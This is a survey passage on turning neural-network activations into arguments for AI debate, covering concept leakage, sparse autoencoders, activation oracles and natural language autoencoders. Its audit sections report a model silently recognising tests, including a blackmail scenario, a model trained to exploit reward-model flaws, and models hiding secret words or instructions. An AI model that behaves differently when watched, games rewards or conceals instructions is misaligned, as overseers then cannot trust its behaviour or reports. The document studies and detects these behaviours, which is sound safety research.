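To keep the graph readable, the system also weakens a more exceptional ship's attack on a truck when a moderately exceptional ship already attacks that truck. The new image enters the graph as an argument too, and attacks any example j with a strength of 1 − E(new, j). This suppresses examples that are more exceptional than the new image and therefore irrelevant to it.

Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust the features, base scores and edges together to improve the final labels. Penalties encourage a sparse graph without loops. Debaters could draw arguments from the finished graph, although the method itself has no agent that selects arguments.

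Gould and Toni measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On five of six tabular datasets, Deep Arguing scored within 1.3 points of a plain network with the same feature extractor. On the sixth, which covers chess endgames, it scored 75.9 against the plain network's 82.4. On images, it beat the plain networks by 84.0 to 82.7 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 96.3 to 93.5 on MNIST. But the plain network's 93.5 is low for MNIST, where simple networks routinely exceed 99, so the image results do not show that Deep Arguing can match a strong classifier.

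In the worked example, the new image is a ship. It attacks all but one of the truck examples as irrelevant, but only one of the ship examples, which was photographed from above. The ships then attack the target argument for "truck", and "ship" wins. All the examples in this graph had a base score of 1, so the learned base scores did not distinguish good examples from bad ones.

The main difficulty is the meaning of "exceptional". The CIFAR-10 experiment used 64 features and set α to 1,000, so even tiny differences push each comparison close to 1 or −1. The formula then mostly counts the features on which each picture has the larger value. A result of about 0.6 means that one picture has the larger value on roughly 51 of the 64. The judge can look at both pictures, but nobody has named the features that decide which one attacks the other.

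### The opaque encoder

In all four systems, a neural network still detects the symbols, and no debater can question how it does so. Marconato and colleagues say that concept-based models compute their activations "in a black-box manner". DEBATES makes this limit part of its rules. The attribute agent may ask why the image is a Laysan, but neither agent may ask why CLIP detected an orange beak.

For visible attributes, the judge can make up for some of this by looking at the photograph. Thauvin and colleagues suspect that the detector confuses the Laysan's yellow beak with an orange one, and a person could settle that at a glance. Such a check is impossible for the unnamed codebook entries in FAX. It works for only half the evidence in DEBATES, because "similar to prototype 4" doesn't describe anything a judge could look for.

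Pictures of prototypical parts can also be misleading. ProtoPNet marks a small patch as the part that matches, but *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that a much larger region influences the match. ProtoArgNet also takes its features from a deep convolutional network, so the same caution applies to its patches. A match labelled "beak" might depend partly on the branch the bird is sitting on.

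### Concept leakage

Even a concept that the encoder detects correctly may not be the reason for the label, because the concept's score can also contain information that does not belong to the concept. This is called concept leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that labels people as male or female stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps predict "male".

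Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained one network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and a second network to tell from those two scores alone whether a digit was odd or even. The dataset for this second task deliberately contained no fours or fives, so neither concept was ever true. The second network should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

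The leakage occurs because a score contains more information than a yes or no. The score for "is a four" depends on how far the digit is from the boundary between fours and everything else, so a seven might score 0.02 and a zero 0.001. These scores correlated with the main direction in which the images vary (−0.72), and that direction alone is enough to predict odd or even 86% of the time. The first network had learned its concepts before it received the odd-or-even task, so training the two parts together did not cause the leakage.

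Training them together can make the problem worse. In another experiment, the label depended on three independent facts, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network that received the true values of those two facts reached an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, because its two concept scores also encoded information about the third fact.

This undermines the case for building the symbols into the network. Suppose a debater defends the label "odd" by citing the low score for "is a four". The network did use that score, and the judge can confirm this by changing the score and seeing the label change. But the debater has described that step of the computation wrongly. "This is not a four" is not the reason for the label, since it is equally true of every even digit in the dataset.

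One remedy is to replace each score with a yes or no, which removes the small differences between low scores. If the detector had answered correctly, this would have left the odd-or-even network with nothing to work from. DEBATES uses such cut-offs for its attributes, but its similarity rankings can still carry any kind of information. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that yes-or-no concepts can leak too, since even a modest number of meaningless ones captured a surprising amount about the images. Adding spare concepts to hold the missing information and removing correlations between concepts also failed to stop leakage in their tests.

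Marconato and colleagues attribute the digit result to using a model trained only on fours and fives on other digits. Their GlanceNets reject inputs that lie too far from the training classes in the latent space or that the network reconstructs poorly. In their illustration, a network trained on fours and fives rejects a three for the first reason and an eight for the second. They report that rejection prevents leakage without reducing accuracy. Rejection suits the digit experiment well, but it would not obviously help in the experiment with three facts, where the inputs were familiar and a concept was missing.

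Two papers propose ways to measure leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* proposes training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept scores. If the second predicts the final label better, the scores must contain extra information. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes removing the most important concepts one after another, on the theory that a model with little leakage should get worse quickly. A debater could present evidence of leakage from either test as a reason to distrust an opponent's symbols.

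### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model cannot recognise reptiles reliably if its list omits "scales". He calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information while each named concept keeps its own identifiable place in the representation. To encourage this, he adds a training term that penalises the model for mislabelling an input after someone has set all the named concepts to their true values.

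He tested this on a version of the CUB bird dataset with only 22 concepts. One model could use only those concepts, while the other also had 500 unnamed activations. The first identified the species correctly 47.61% of the time and the second 73.31%. They were almost equally good at detecting the named concepts, and the second responded better to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two copies of the first model trained from different starting points. He asks why the second model shouldn't count as interpretable if the first does.

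The second model was right on at least a quarter of the images where the first was wrong, and the named concepts alone cannot explain that. The five largest weights may well belong to the same concepts in both models, but hundreds of small weights can add up to more than five large ones. A debater who cites only the named concepts may therefore leave out whatever determined the label.

Still, his design is better for debate than hidden leakage because it keeps the extra information in separate activations, so anyone can calculate how much of a label's score came from them. The rules could require debaters to disclose that share, and a judge could discount arguments about labels that depended mostly on unnamed evidence. That doesn't work when the leakage is hidden, because nobody knows that "young" also encodes information about a basketball team.

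### A new model instead of an explanation of the old one

These systems explain only their own decisions. If a hospital wants to know why its current classifier missed a tumour, ProtoArgNet can give reasons for its own reading of the scan, but the classifier may have missed the tumour for different reasons. FAX, by contrast, is meant to describe an existing classifier.

Supporters can reply that the hospital should replace the classifier, and sometimes this would take little extra work. DEBATES uses existing encoders and changes only the last step. For CIFAR-10, Gould and Toni froze a trained network and trained only the small networks that compute base scores and edges. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that his extra training term lengthened training by about 10% for one type of model. The DEBATES and Deep Arguing results suggest that the replacement need not be much less accurate, although OCEAN's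 results show that it can be.

This reply holds only if the model has a last step that someone can replace. All four systems choose from a fixed set of labels for an image or a row of a table. A language model writes open-ended text one token at a time, and a list of concepts drawn up in advance is unlikely to cover everything it might need to write. Anyone who wants symbolic arguments about such a model will probably have to extract them from its existing activations.

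## Language-model activations turned into features and sentences

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model from Anthropic, sometimes answered English messages in Russian. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated the model's activations into text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Well before the first Russian word of a reply, the translations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. A debater could state and defend that claim, but a codebook of a few hundred entries is unlikely to contain it, and a concept bottleneck would contain it only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

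This section makes the case for giving debaters a vocabulary as rich as language. Current methods either break an activation into features from a very large learned dictionary or train another language model to describe the activation in sentences. Sentences are more expressive than features, but they can also describe things that the activation never contained.

### Sparse autoencoders

The dictionary approach rests on the superposition hypothesis, which *Sparse Transformer* (2026) summarises as the claim that any activation is a sum of a few feature vectors, each multiplied by some amount. This would help in the earlier example of whiskers and headlights, where a cat produces the activation (1, 0) across the two neurons and a car produces (1, 1). With (1, 0) as the direction for whiskers and (1, 1) as the direction for headlights, the car's activation is one unit of headlights and no whiskers,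 which removes the false argument from whiskers.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without anyone labelling them. It has two parts:

- The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths, f = max(0, Wx + b). There are usually many more features than neurons, but most of them are zero for any given input.
- The decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths, x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature.

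Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f(i)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose all directions have length 1. The autoencoder could rebuild the car's activation from two directions, one along each neuron, with a strength of 1 each and a total penalty of 2λ. It could also use a single diagonal direction with a strength of about 1.41, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the total loss is lower with the single "headlights" direction.

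The result is still a list of numbered directions, and each needs a description. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, look at both which texts activate a feature and how the model's output changes when someone intervenes on it. Their automated agent describes the feature's inputs, its effect on outputs, and the connection between them. On features of Google's Gemma models, it beat an earlier method by 13.1 percentage points at describing inputs, and another by 38.9 points at describing outputs. A debater needs both descriptions to state what claim a feature represents and which way that claim pushes the model's output.

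*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders had been applied to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. It also lists problems with the method, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. The last problem is awkward for debate because two debaters who each trained an autoencoder on the same model could end up with different vocabularies of features, and the judge would have no obvious reason to prefer either one.

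### Attribution graphs

Researchers use attribution graphs to estimate which active features led to a model's output, because a list of those features doesn't show this. The nodes are the words of a prompt, the features active on it and the possible outputs. Each edge is an estimate of how much one node raised or lowered another's value.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to study how Opus 4.6 handled a rigged tool. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to run code. The tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", from an answer the model had computed while reading the question, outcompeted a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

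One could read this as a bipolar argumentation framework in which the first feature supports the output "491" and the second supports its rival. A debater who accuses the model of ignoring its tool could cite the first feature, and an opponent could cite the second to show that the tool's result did enter the computation. The arithmetic also fits this reading, because each edge in Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work is the source feature's activation multiplied by a connecting weight, and Albini and colleagues use the same product to label supports and attacks. These activations are never negative, so the sign of the weight determines the label, as it does in Potyka's work.

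Albini and colleagues proposed this reading for the nodes of a network in general. Applying it to a language model's attribution graph is an inference, and no published study seems to have done so.

The graphs also cover only part of what a model does. In the 2025 work, Ameisen and colleagues built them from a replacement model, which substitutes sparse features for the part of each layer that processes each word separately. Its output matched the original model's in about half of cases. In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The first figure measures fidelity and the second is the researchers' opinion, so they can't be combined into one estimate of coverage.

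Error nodes in the graph account for any difference between the replacement and the original. In an argument graph, these would be supports and attacks with no claim attached. The 2025 graphs also treat as fixed which earlier words the model attends to, so a debater could show that the number 491 reached the answer, but not why the model attended to it.

### Activation Oracles

A verbaliser turns activations into sentences without using a dictionary. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the question-answering version, LatentQA, by training a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training and tested the resulting model on problems very different from any it had been trained on.

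An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one under investigation. Its prompt contains the question and some placeholder words. In an early layer, the method changes the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder by adding an activation v from the target:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the formula rescales v to that length, keeping its direction, and adds it to h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 10), it is rescaled to (0, 5), and the new activation is (3, 9). Karvonen and colleagues add the rescaled v to h because overwriting h made the activations grow excessively during training.

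The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- It answers questions about an assistant's hidden instructions. The assistant might have orders to talk like a pirate, for instance, and the oracle has to describe its tone from the activations.
- It answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- It predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations in the original text. Any text can supply examples of this task, so nobody has to label them.

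Training took only 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The main tests involved secrets. In one, researchers had trained 20 copies of a Gemma model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle, which had never been trained on activations from such a model, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that used no activations did better than the oracle. The strongest methods of that kind started a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's turn and had the model finish it.

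A further test measured whether the oracle could recover facts that fine-tuning had put into the model. The researchers taught models the favourite food, sport and so on of 100 invented people, then collected activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% with all the training data, and accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The facts were not in the prompt, so the oracle could not have got them just by reconstructing the text. Other researchers have directly tested whether verbalisers generally convey more than the text. The scores are low partly because the models' own knowledge was brittle. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of them.

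Guesses that are right 21% of the time can be valuable to an investigator who can check each one, but they are much less impressive as testimony before a judge.

Debaters can also choose what to ask the oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles, rewording a question moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. One of these oracles, when asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence, because a question such as "Does the model represent the user as Russian?" suggests its own answer.

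### Natural Language Autoencoders

A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a question. It has the shape of a sparse autoencoder, but text takes the place of the feature list. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor R has to rebuild h from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the target model. Training minimises the average squared error

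L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/E, where E is the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of that error remains.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early runs without preliminary training, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text preceding each activation, which brought the variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then made the verbaliser more likely to produce descriptions from which the reconstructor could accurately rebuild the activation, while the reconstructor trained on the same descriptions. A penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting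 too far from its starting point. By the end of training, the variance explained had reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two parts could still have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their paragraphs before passing them to the reconstructor. Accuracy fell only slightly, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

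A drawback of this preparation is that the verbaliser starts with one model's guesses about what goes on inside another. For the summaries, the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, and they admit that this "deliberately leads the witness". Later training corrects a guess only if the correction improves reconstruction.

The descriptions became more informative during training, as measured by five tests in which the researchers knew roughly what the activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing versions of an NLA but don't show that an NLA is needed.

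The editing experiments are more informative about whether the descriptions are faithful. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, rebuilt an activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. At sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This is some evidence that the description was faithful, because editing a merely plausible one would not obviously have this effect. But this method worked only about half the time, and replacing the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme.

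### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its checks of Opus 4.6 before release. For the Russian replies, the descriptions led researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They then found matching training data. The descriptions were useful in the way a debater's argument should be, because they pointed to something people could verify without trusting the verbaliser.

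The audit also examined evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

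To measure this more widely, the researchers behind Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of being tested. They flagged responses on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output.

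Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic, and it rose when they pushed the activations in a direction associated with being tested. On the blackmail test, however, the NLA found less awareness than the model had expressed openly. The sample of 50 tokens mostly missed the relevant passage, and even the tokens next to it gave no sign of awareness. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but a debater should not present 26% as the share of problems on which the model knew it was being tested.

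The strongest evidence for sentences over features comes from an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. It did odd things, like putting chocolate in recipes, because an invented academic paper in its training data claimed that reward models score such things highly. An auditing agent won if it identified the common cause of the oddities. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents with other tools won less than 3% of the time.

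Sparse autoencoders did not help. Their dictionary had a feature for chocolate in recipes but no clear feature for reward-model bias, which explained the chocolate. The NLA's descriptions sometimes explicitly mentioned known reward-model biases, but agents with NLAs still lost at least 85% of their games. The result also depended on choosing the right layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

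### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain falsehoods. In the rabbit example, the description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that contained nothing like it. Another description, for a passage on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

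The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, even though reconstruction improved greatly. One reason may be that a wrong detail can still help reconstruct the activation, which is what the objective rewards. For example, if the text is about the Joseon dynasty, a description that names the wrong Joseon king still identifies the right dynasty. This fits the finding that deleting false but relevant claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones.

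A judge can catch an invented king by checking the original text, but an invented reason for the model's answer is much harder to catch because there is no text to check it against. Oracles can also fail by omission. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that training an oracle on a model that hides a concept can make the oracle worse at naming that concept.

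### Confidence in an oracle's answers

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracle to express uncertainty, and it often guesses, so a confidence estimate that indicated which answers to trust would help. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. They tested four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each pairing of method and oracle. There were 20 possible words, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

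The next table gives each method's AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of the confidence score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer's own words | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
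| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Scores for all 20 candidate words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The confidence score that an oracle writes is useless for judging whether its answer is right. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" nearly every time, and Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. If a debater told the judge that "the oracle is 95% sure", the figure would reflect how chat models habitually state confidence, not how likely the answer is to be right.

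Scoring the candidates worked best, raising accuracy from 41% to 65% on Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B. When the oracles wrote freely, most of their mistakes were generic words such as "secret" or "password". Scoring only the 20 candidates excludes those words, so the oracles evidently had more information than their written answers conveyed.

This suits debate fairly well because two debaters who commit to opposing answers supply the candidates. Instead of asking an open question, the judge could have the oracle score "the refusal depended on the applicant's income" against "the refusal depended on the applicant's address". But the experiment always included the right word among the candidates. If both debaters are wrong, the method will still score one of them higher, perhaps with high confidence. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates. For that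 case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using the agreement among repeated answers.

### Preference training

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to reduce invented content through training. In their method, AVPO, one model uses an activation to write out the text that the target model was processing, and a second model answers questions from that text alone. If an answer is wrong, people can check whether the relevant fact was already missing from the intermediate text.

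The first model learns to reproduce source texts and then goes through preference training. For each activation it produces eight attempts, which receive scores of

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

G measures whether the attempt supports a correct answer about the gist of the source, D does the same for a detail, and A measures how much the names and numbers in the two texts overlap. Suppose the source describes an awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner. The attempt "an award ceremony was held" would score well on G but poorly on D and A, while an attempt that named the wrong host would lose points on A. Training then makes higher-scoring attempts more likely relative to lower-scoring ones.

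When a small Qwen model read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the average of the gist and detail scores rose from 0.389 to 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier verbaliser. Fine-tuning on the preferred attempts alone barely helped, so the contrast with worse attempts seems to matter. Qwen3-32B both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so some of the gain may reflect its grading biases. The share of outputs with heavy repetition also rose, from 1.5% to 36.6%.

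In a further test on 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, Llama read its own activations. A different grader judged this test, and simple rules checked the patients' names, ages and sexes.

| Method | Invents a name | Right name | Age within two years | Right sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 99% | 1% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 90% | 9% | 39% | 100% |
| AVPO before preference training | 6% | 0% | 49% | 96% |
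| AVPO after preference training | 10% | 3% | 27% | 70% |
| No information about the patient | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO invents far fewer names than the question-answering verbalisers, and did so even before preference training, which slightly raised its rate of invented names. The improvement appears to come from having the model write a text, where it can leave out a name, instead of answering a question about it. Preference training also reduced accuracy on age and sex, and the final model identified sex no better than a method with no information about the patient.

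AVPO's scores also reward only recovering what the target model read, so a perfect output would be a copy of the input, which the judge may already have. Debaters arguing about the model's reasons need to know what it inferred from the text and which inferences affected its answer.

### From sentences to arguments

A sentence still has to become an argument that supports or attacks something. In Argumentative LLMs, a method Freedman, Dejl and colleagues presented in 2024, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a base score. The arguments form a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, and a gradual semantics computes whether the claim is strong enough to accept. A user who disagrees with an argument can change its score and see how this affects the verdict.

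However, the text in this system comes from the model's output, and nothing ties it to the activations. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (2024) defines argumentative explanations more generally. Under its definition, an argument graph explains a model's prediction if it includes the prediction and some elements of the input, even if none of its arguments correspond to anything that happened inside the model.

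Verbalised activations could provide that link. In the following example, which is invented along with all its numbers, a bank's language model refuses a loan and two debaters disagree about why.

1. **Activation.** At the end of the applicant's address, one layer produces a list of several thousand numbers that begins 0.83, −1.20, 0.07.
2. **Sentence.** A verbaliser turns the list into "Applicant from a low-income district, default likely. Earlier bankruptcy."
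3. **Claim.** The first debater claims that the refusal depended on the district. The claim starts with a base score of 0.5.
4. **Support.** The first debater cites the sentence. It gets a base score of 0.6 because the same theme appears at six of the ten nearest tokens.
5. **Attack on the support.** The second debater points out that the application mentions no bankruptcy, so the verbaliser invented part of its description. This objection has a base score of 0.5.
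6. **Attack on the claim.** The second debater also changes the address to one in a rich district, reruns the model, and gets another refusal. This argument has a base score of 0.7.

Under the DF-QuAD rule, the objection about the bankruptcy halves the strength of the cited sentence, from 0.6 to 0.3. The attack on the claim then exceeds the support by 0.4, so the claim's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Unlike the players in FAX, these debaters can dispute the evidence as well as add to it.

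The example also has a gap between evidence and claim that better verbalisers would not close. The sentence is evidence that the activation carried information about the district, but the claim is that the refusal depended on that information, and a model can represent information without using it. Rerunning the model with a different address came closest to settling the matter, and this did not require reading any activations. The verbaliser helped by suggesting what to test, much as it did with the Russian replies.

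There seems to be no published study in which debaters cite verbalised activations or sparse features to a judge. The nearest experiment is probably the auditing game with Haiku 3.5, in which an agent collected NLA descriptions and wrote a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded. The researchers had extended the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model. But the agent had no opponent to challenge its descriptions or propose another cause.

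Research on debate gives some reason to think the missing opponent matters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models argued about a story that the judge could not read, and training them to win made the judge slightly but significantly more accurate. Training a single model to argue for an assigned answer was less effective, partly because the judge never learned how strong the case for the other answer was. Those debaters argued from the story's text, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with arguments drawn from activations.

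## The view that symbols only approximate what a network computes

Some researchers suspect that what a neural network computes has no exact translation into the concepts people use. If they are right, better training might still stop a verbaliser from naming the wrong Korean king, but even the best possible symbols would describe the computation only roughly. The dispute goes back to the 1980s, when it was about the human mind and the other side held that anything able to think must contain structured symbols.

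### Concepts as approximations

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) sets out what a theory of the mind based on neural networks should claim. In his account, a concept such as "whiskers" is a pattern of activity over many units. Exact equations govern the units, but generally not the patterns. To find out how "whiskers" affects "cat", one has to work it out from the units, usually only approximately. A description in terms of concepts therefore leaves out part of the processing, relies on loose qualitative terms, or is accurate only under idealised conditions.

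Symbols only approximate the computation because of nonlinear functions. If every unit only adds up its weighted inputs, the patterns follow the same kind of laws as the units. But most useful networks also pass the sum through a nonlinear function such as φ, the logistic function in Potyka's rule. Suppose the pattern for "whiskers" adds 2 to a unit's sum, and so does the pattern for "pointed ears". A sum of 0 gives the unit a value of 0.50, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of 4 gives 0.98. Whiskers therefore raise the value by 0.38 in a photograph without pointed ears, but only by 0.10 in a photograph with them. A debater who says that whiskers support "cat" with a strength of 0.38 is right about only some photographs.

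Potyka's argument graphs avoid approximation error because they describe each neuron exactly, but they don't attach claims to the neurons. If Smolensky is right, debaters usually can't have a description of a network that is both exact and meaningful.

He compared the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics. Classical mechanics works well for large objects, although quantum mechanics is the accurate theory. One of his examples is a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as how the voltages change if a resistance increases. Its designers spread Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, over many units that each stand for one permitted combination of changes. The law itself is not stated anywhere in the network. The network still always reaches the right answer, as if it were following the law, when the question is well posed and time is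 unlimited. If the information is inconsistent or there is too little time, it satisfies as many constraints as it can and may violate Ohm's law.

A debater could claim that this network applies Ohm's law and pass every test that used well-posed questions. But the claim would fail on the odd cases, where a judge is most likely to want an explanation.

Smolensky presented these ideas as hypotheses and did not try to prove them. He also made an exception for conscious rule-following, such as a novice working through a physics problem with memorised rules. He thought symbols could describe this kind of processing with reasonable precision, even in a neural network.

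### The case for structured symbols

In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued instead that thought needs symbols that combine according to their structure, and that neural networks could at best explain how the brain implements such a system. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) restates Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument, which is that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this property by construction because it puts the same symbols into different positions, but the neural networks of the 1980s did not have it.

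If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, a network that really reasons must contain something like the symbols debaters need, and one could extract them by finding how the network encodes them.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such a code. (Smolensky is one of the researchers.) They started from a weakness in the idea that an activation is a sum of concepts. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) regardless of which animal does the chasing. To record the difference, the researchers pair each word, or filler, with a role such as subject or object. Each role has its own list of numbers, and multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role gives a grid. Let the subject be (1, 0) and the object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a grid with the rows (1, 3) and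 (2, 1), while "dogs chase cats" gives (3, 1) and (1, 2). The full formula for an activation is

W(Σ f(i) ⊗ r(i)) + b

Here f(i) is a filler, r(i) is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication that produces the grid, and W and b turn the summed grids into a list of the right length.

The researchers fitted this formula to the activations of several networks, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and let the rest of the network run. The most ambitious test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. They replaced every layer's activations for the part of the input that varied. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its original level on every task.

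They also edited single symbols. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the numbers for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the numbers for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the behaviour changed as intended 90.3% of the time on average. Such a result would be hard to explain if the symbols were only a convenient way of talking about the network. (Causal abstraction is the formal theory of how much edits like these can establish.)

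The formula's success is more informative because it could have failed. For a small network that reverses lists of letters, the formula worked almost perfectly when the roles combined positions counted from both ends of the list, but poorly when they used only positions counted from the left.

### Where the symbols fall short

McCoy and colleagues think that networks come close to being symbolic systems without quite becoming them, so they do not conclude that Fodor and Pylyshyn were right. One reason is that nearly a tenth of the edits failed. Another comes from an experiment in which they trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activation at the full stop. This network reproduced 71% of complex sentences exactly from activations in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's approximations of those activations.

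The researchers interpret the approximation as a cleaner version of a structure that is noisy in the model. This seems plausible, but the formula computes its approximation from the words of the sentence, so it can also restore information that the activation had partly lost. Either way, a debater who relied on the formula would describe a tidier computation than the one that took place. If noise in the activation caused the model to make a mistake, the description would omit that cause.

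The accuracy scores have a similar limitation because they measure how many answers are correct, not how many match the original model's. GPT-OSS solved 76% of the syllogisms, and a symbolic replacement could score about the same while failing on different syllogisms. That would be acceptable in research on how networks represent structure, but debaters often need to explain a particular wrong answer.

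The symbolic description may also be more detailed than the network's representation. If a network tracks only positions from the left, a formula that uses positions from both ends can still fit it perfectly, so a debater might cite a distinction that the network does not make. The researchers also chose the roles for narrow tasks whose structure they already understood, and nobody has a comparable list of roles for a task such as deciding whether to grant a loan.

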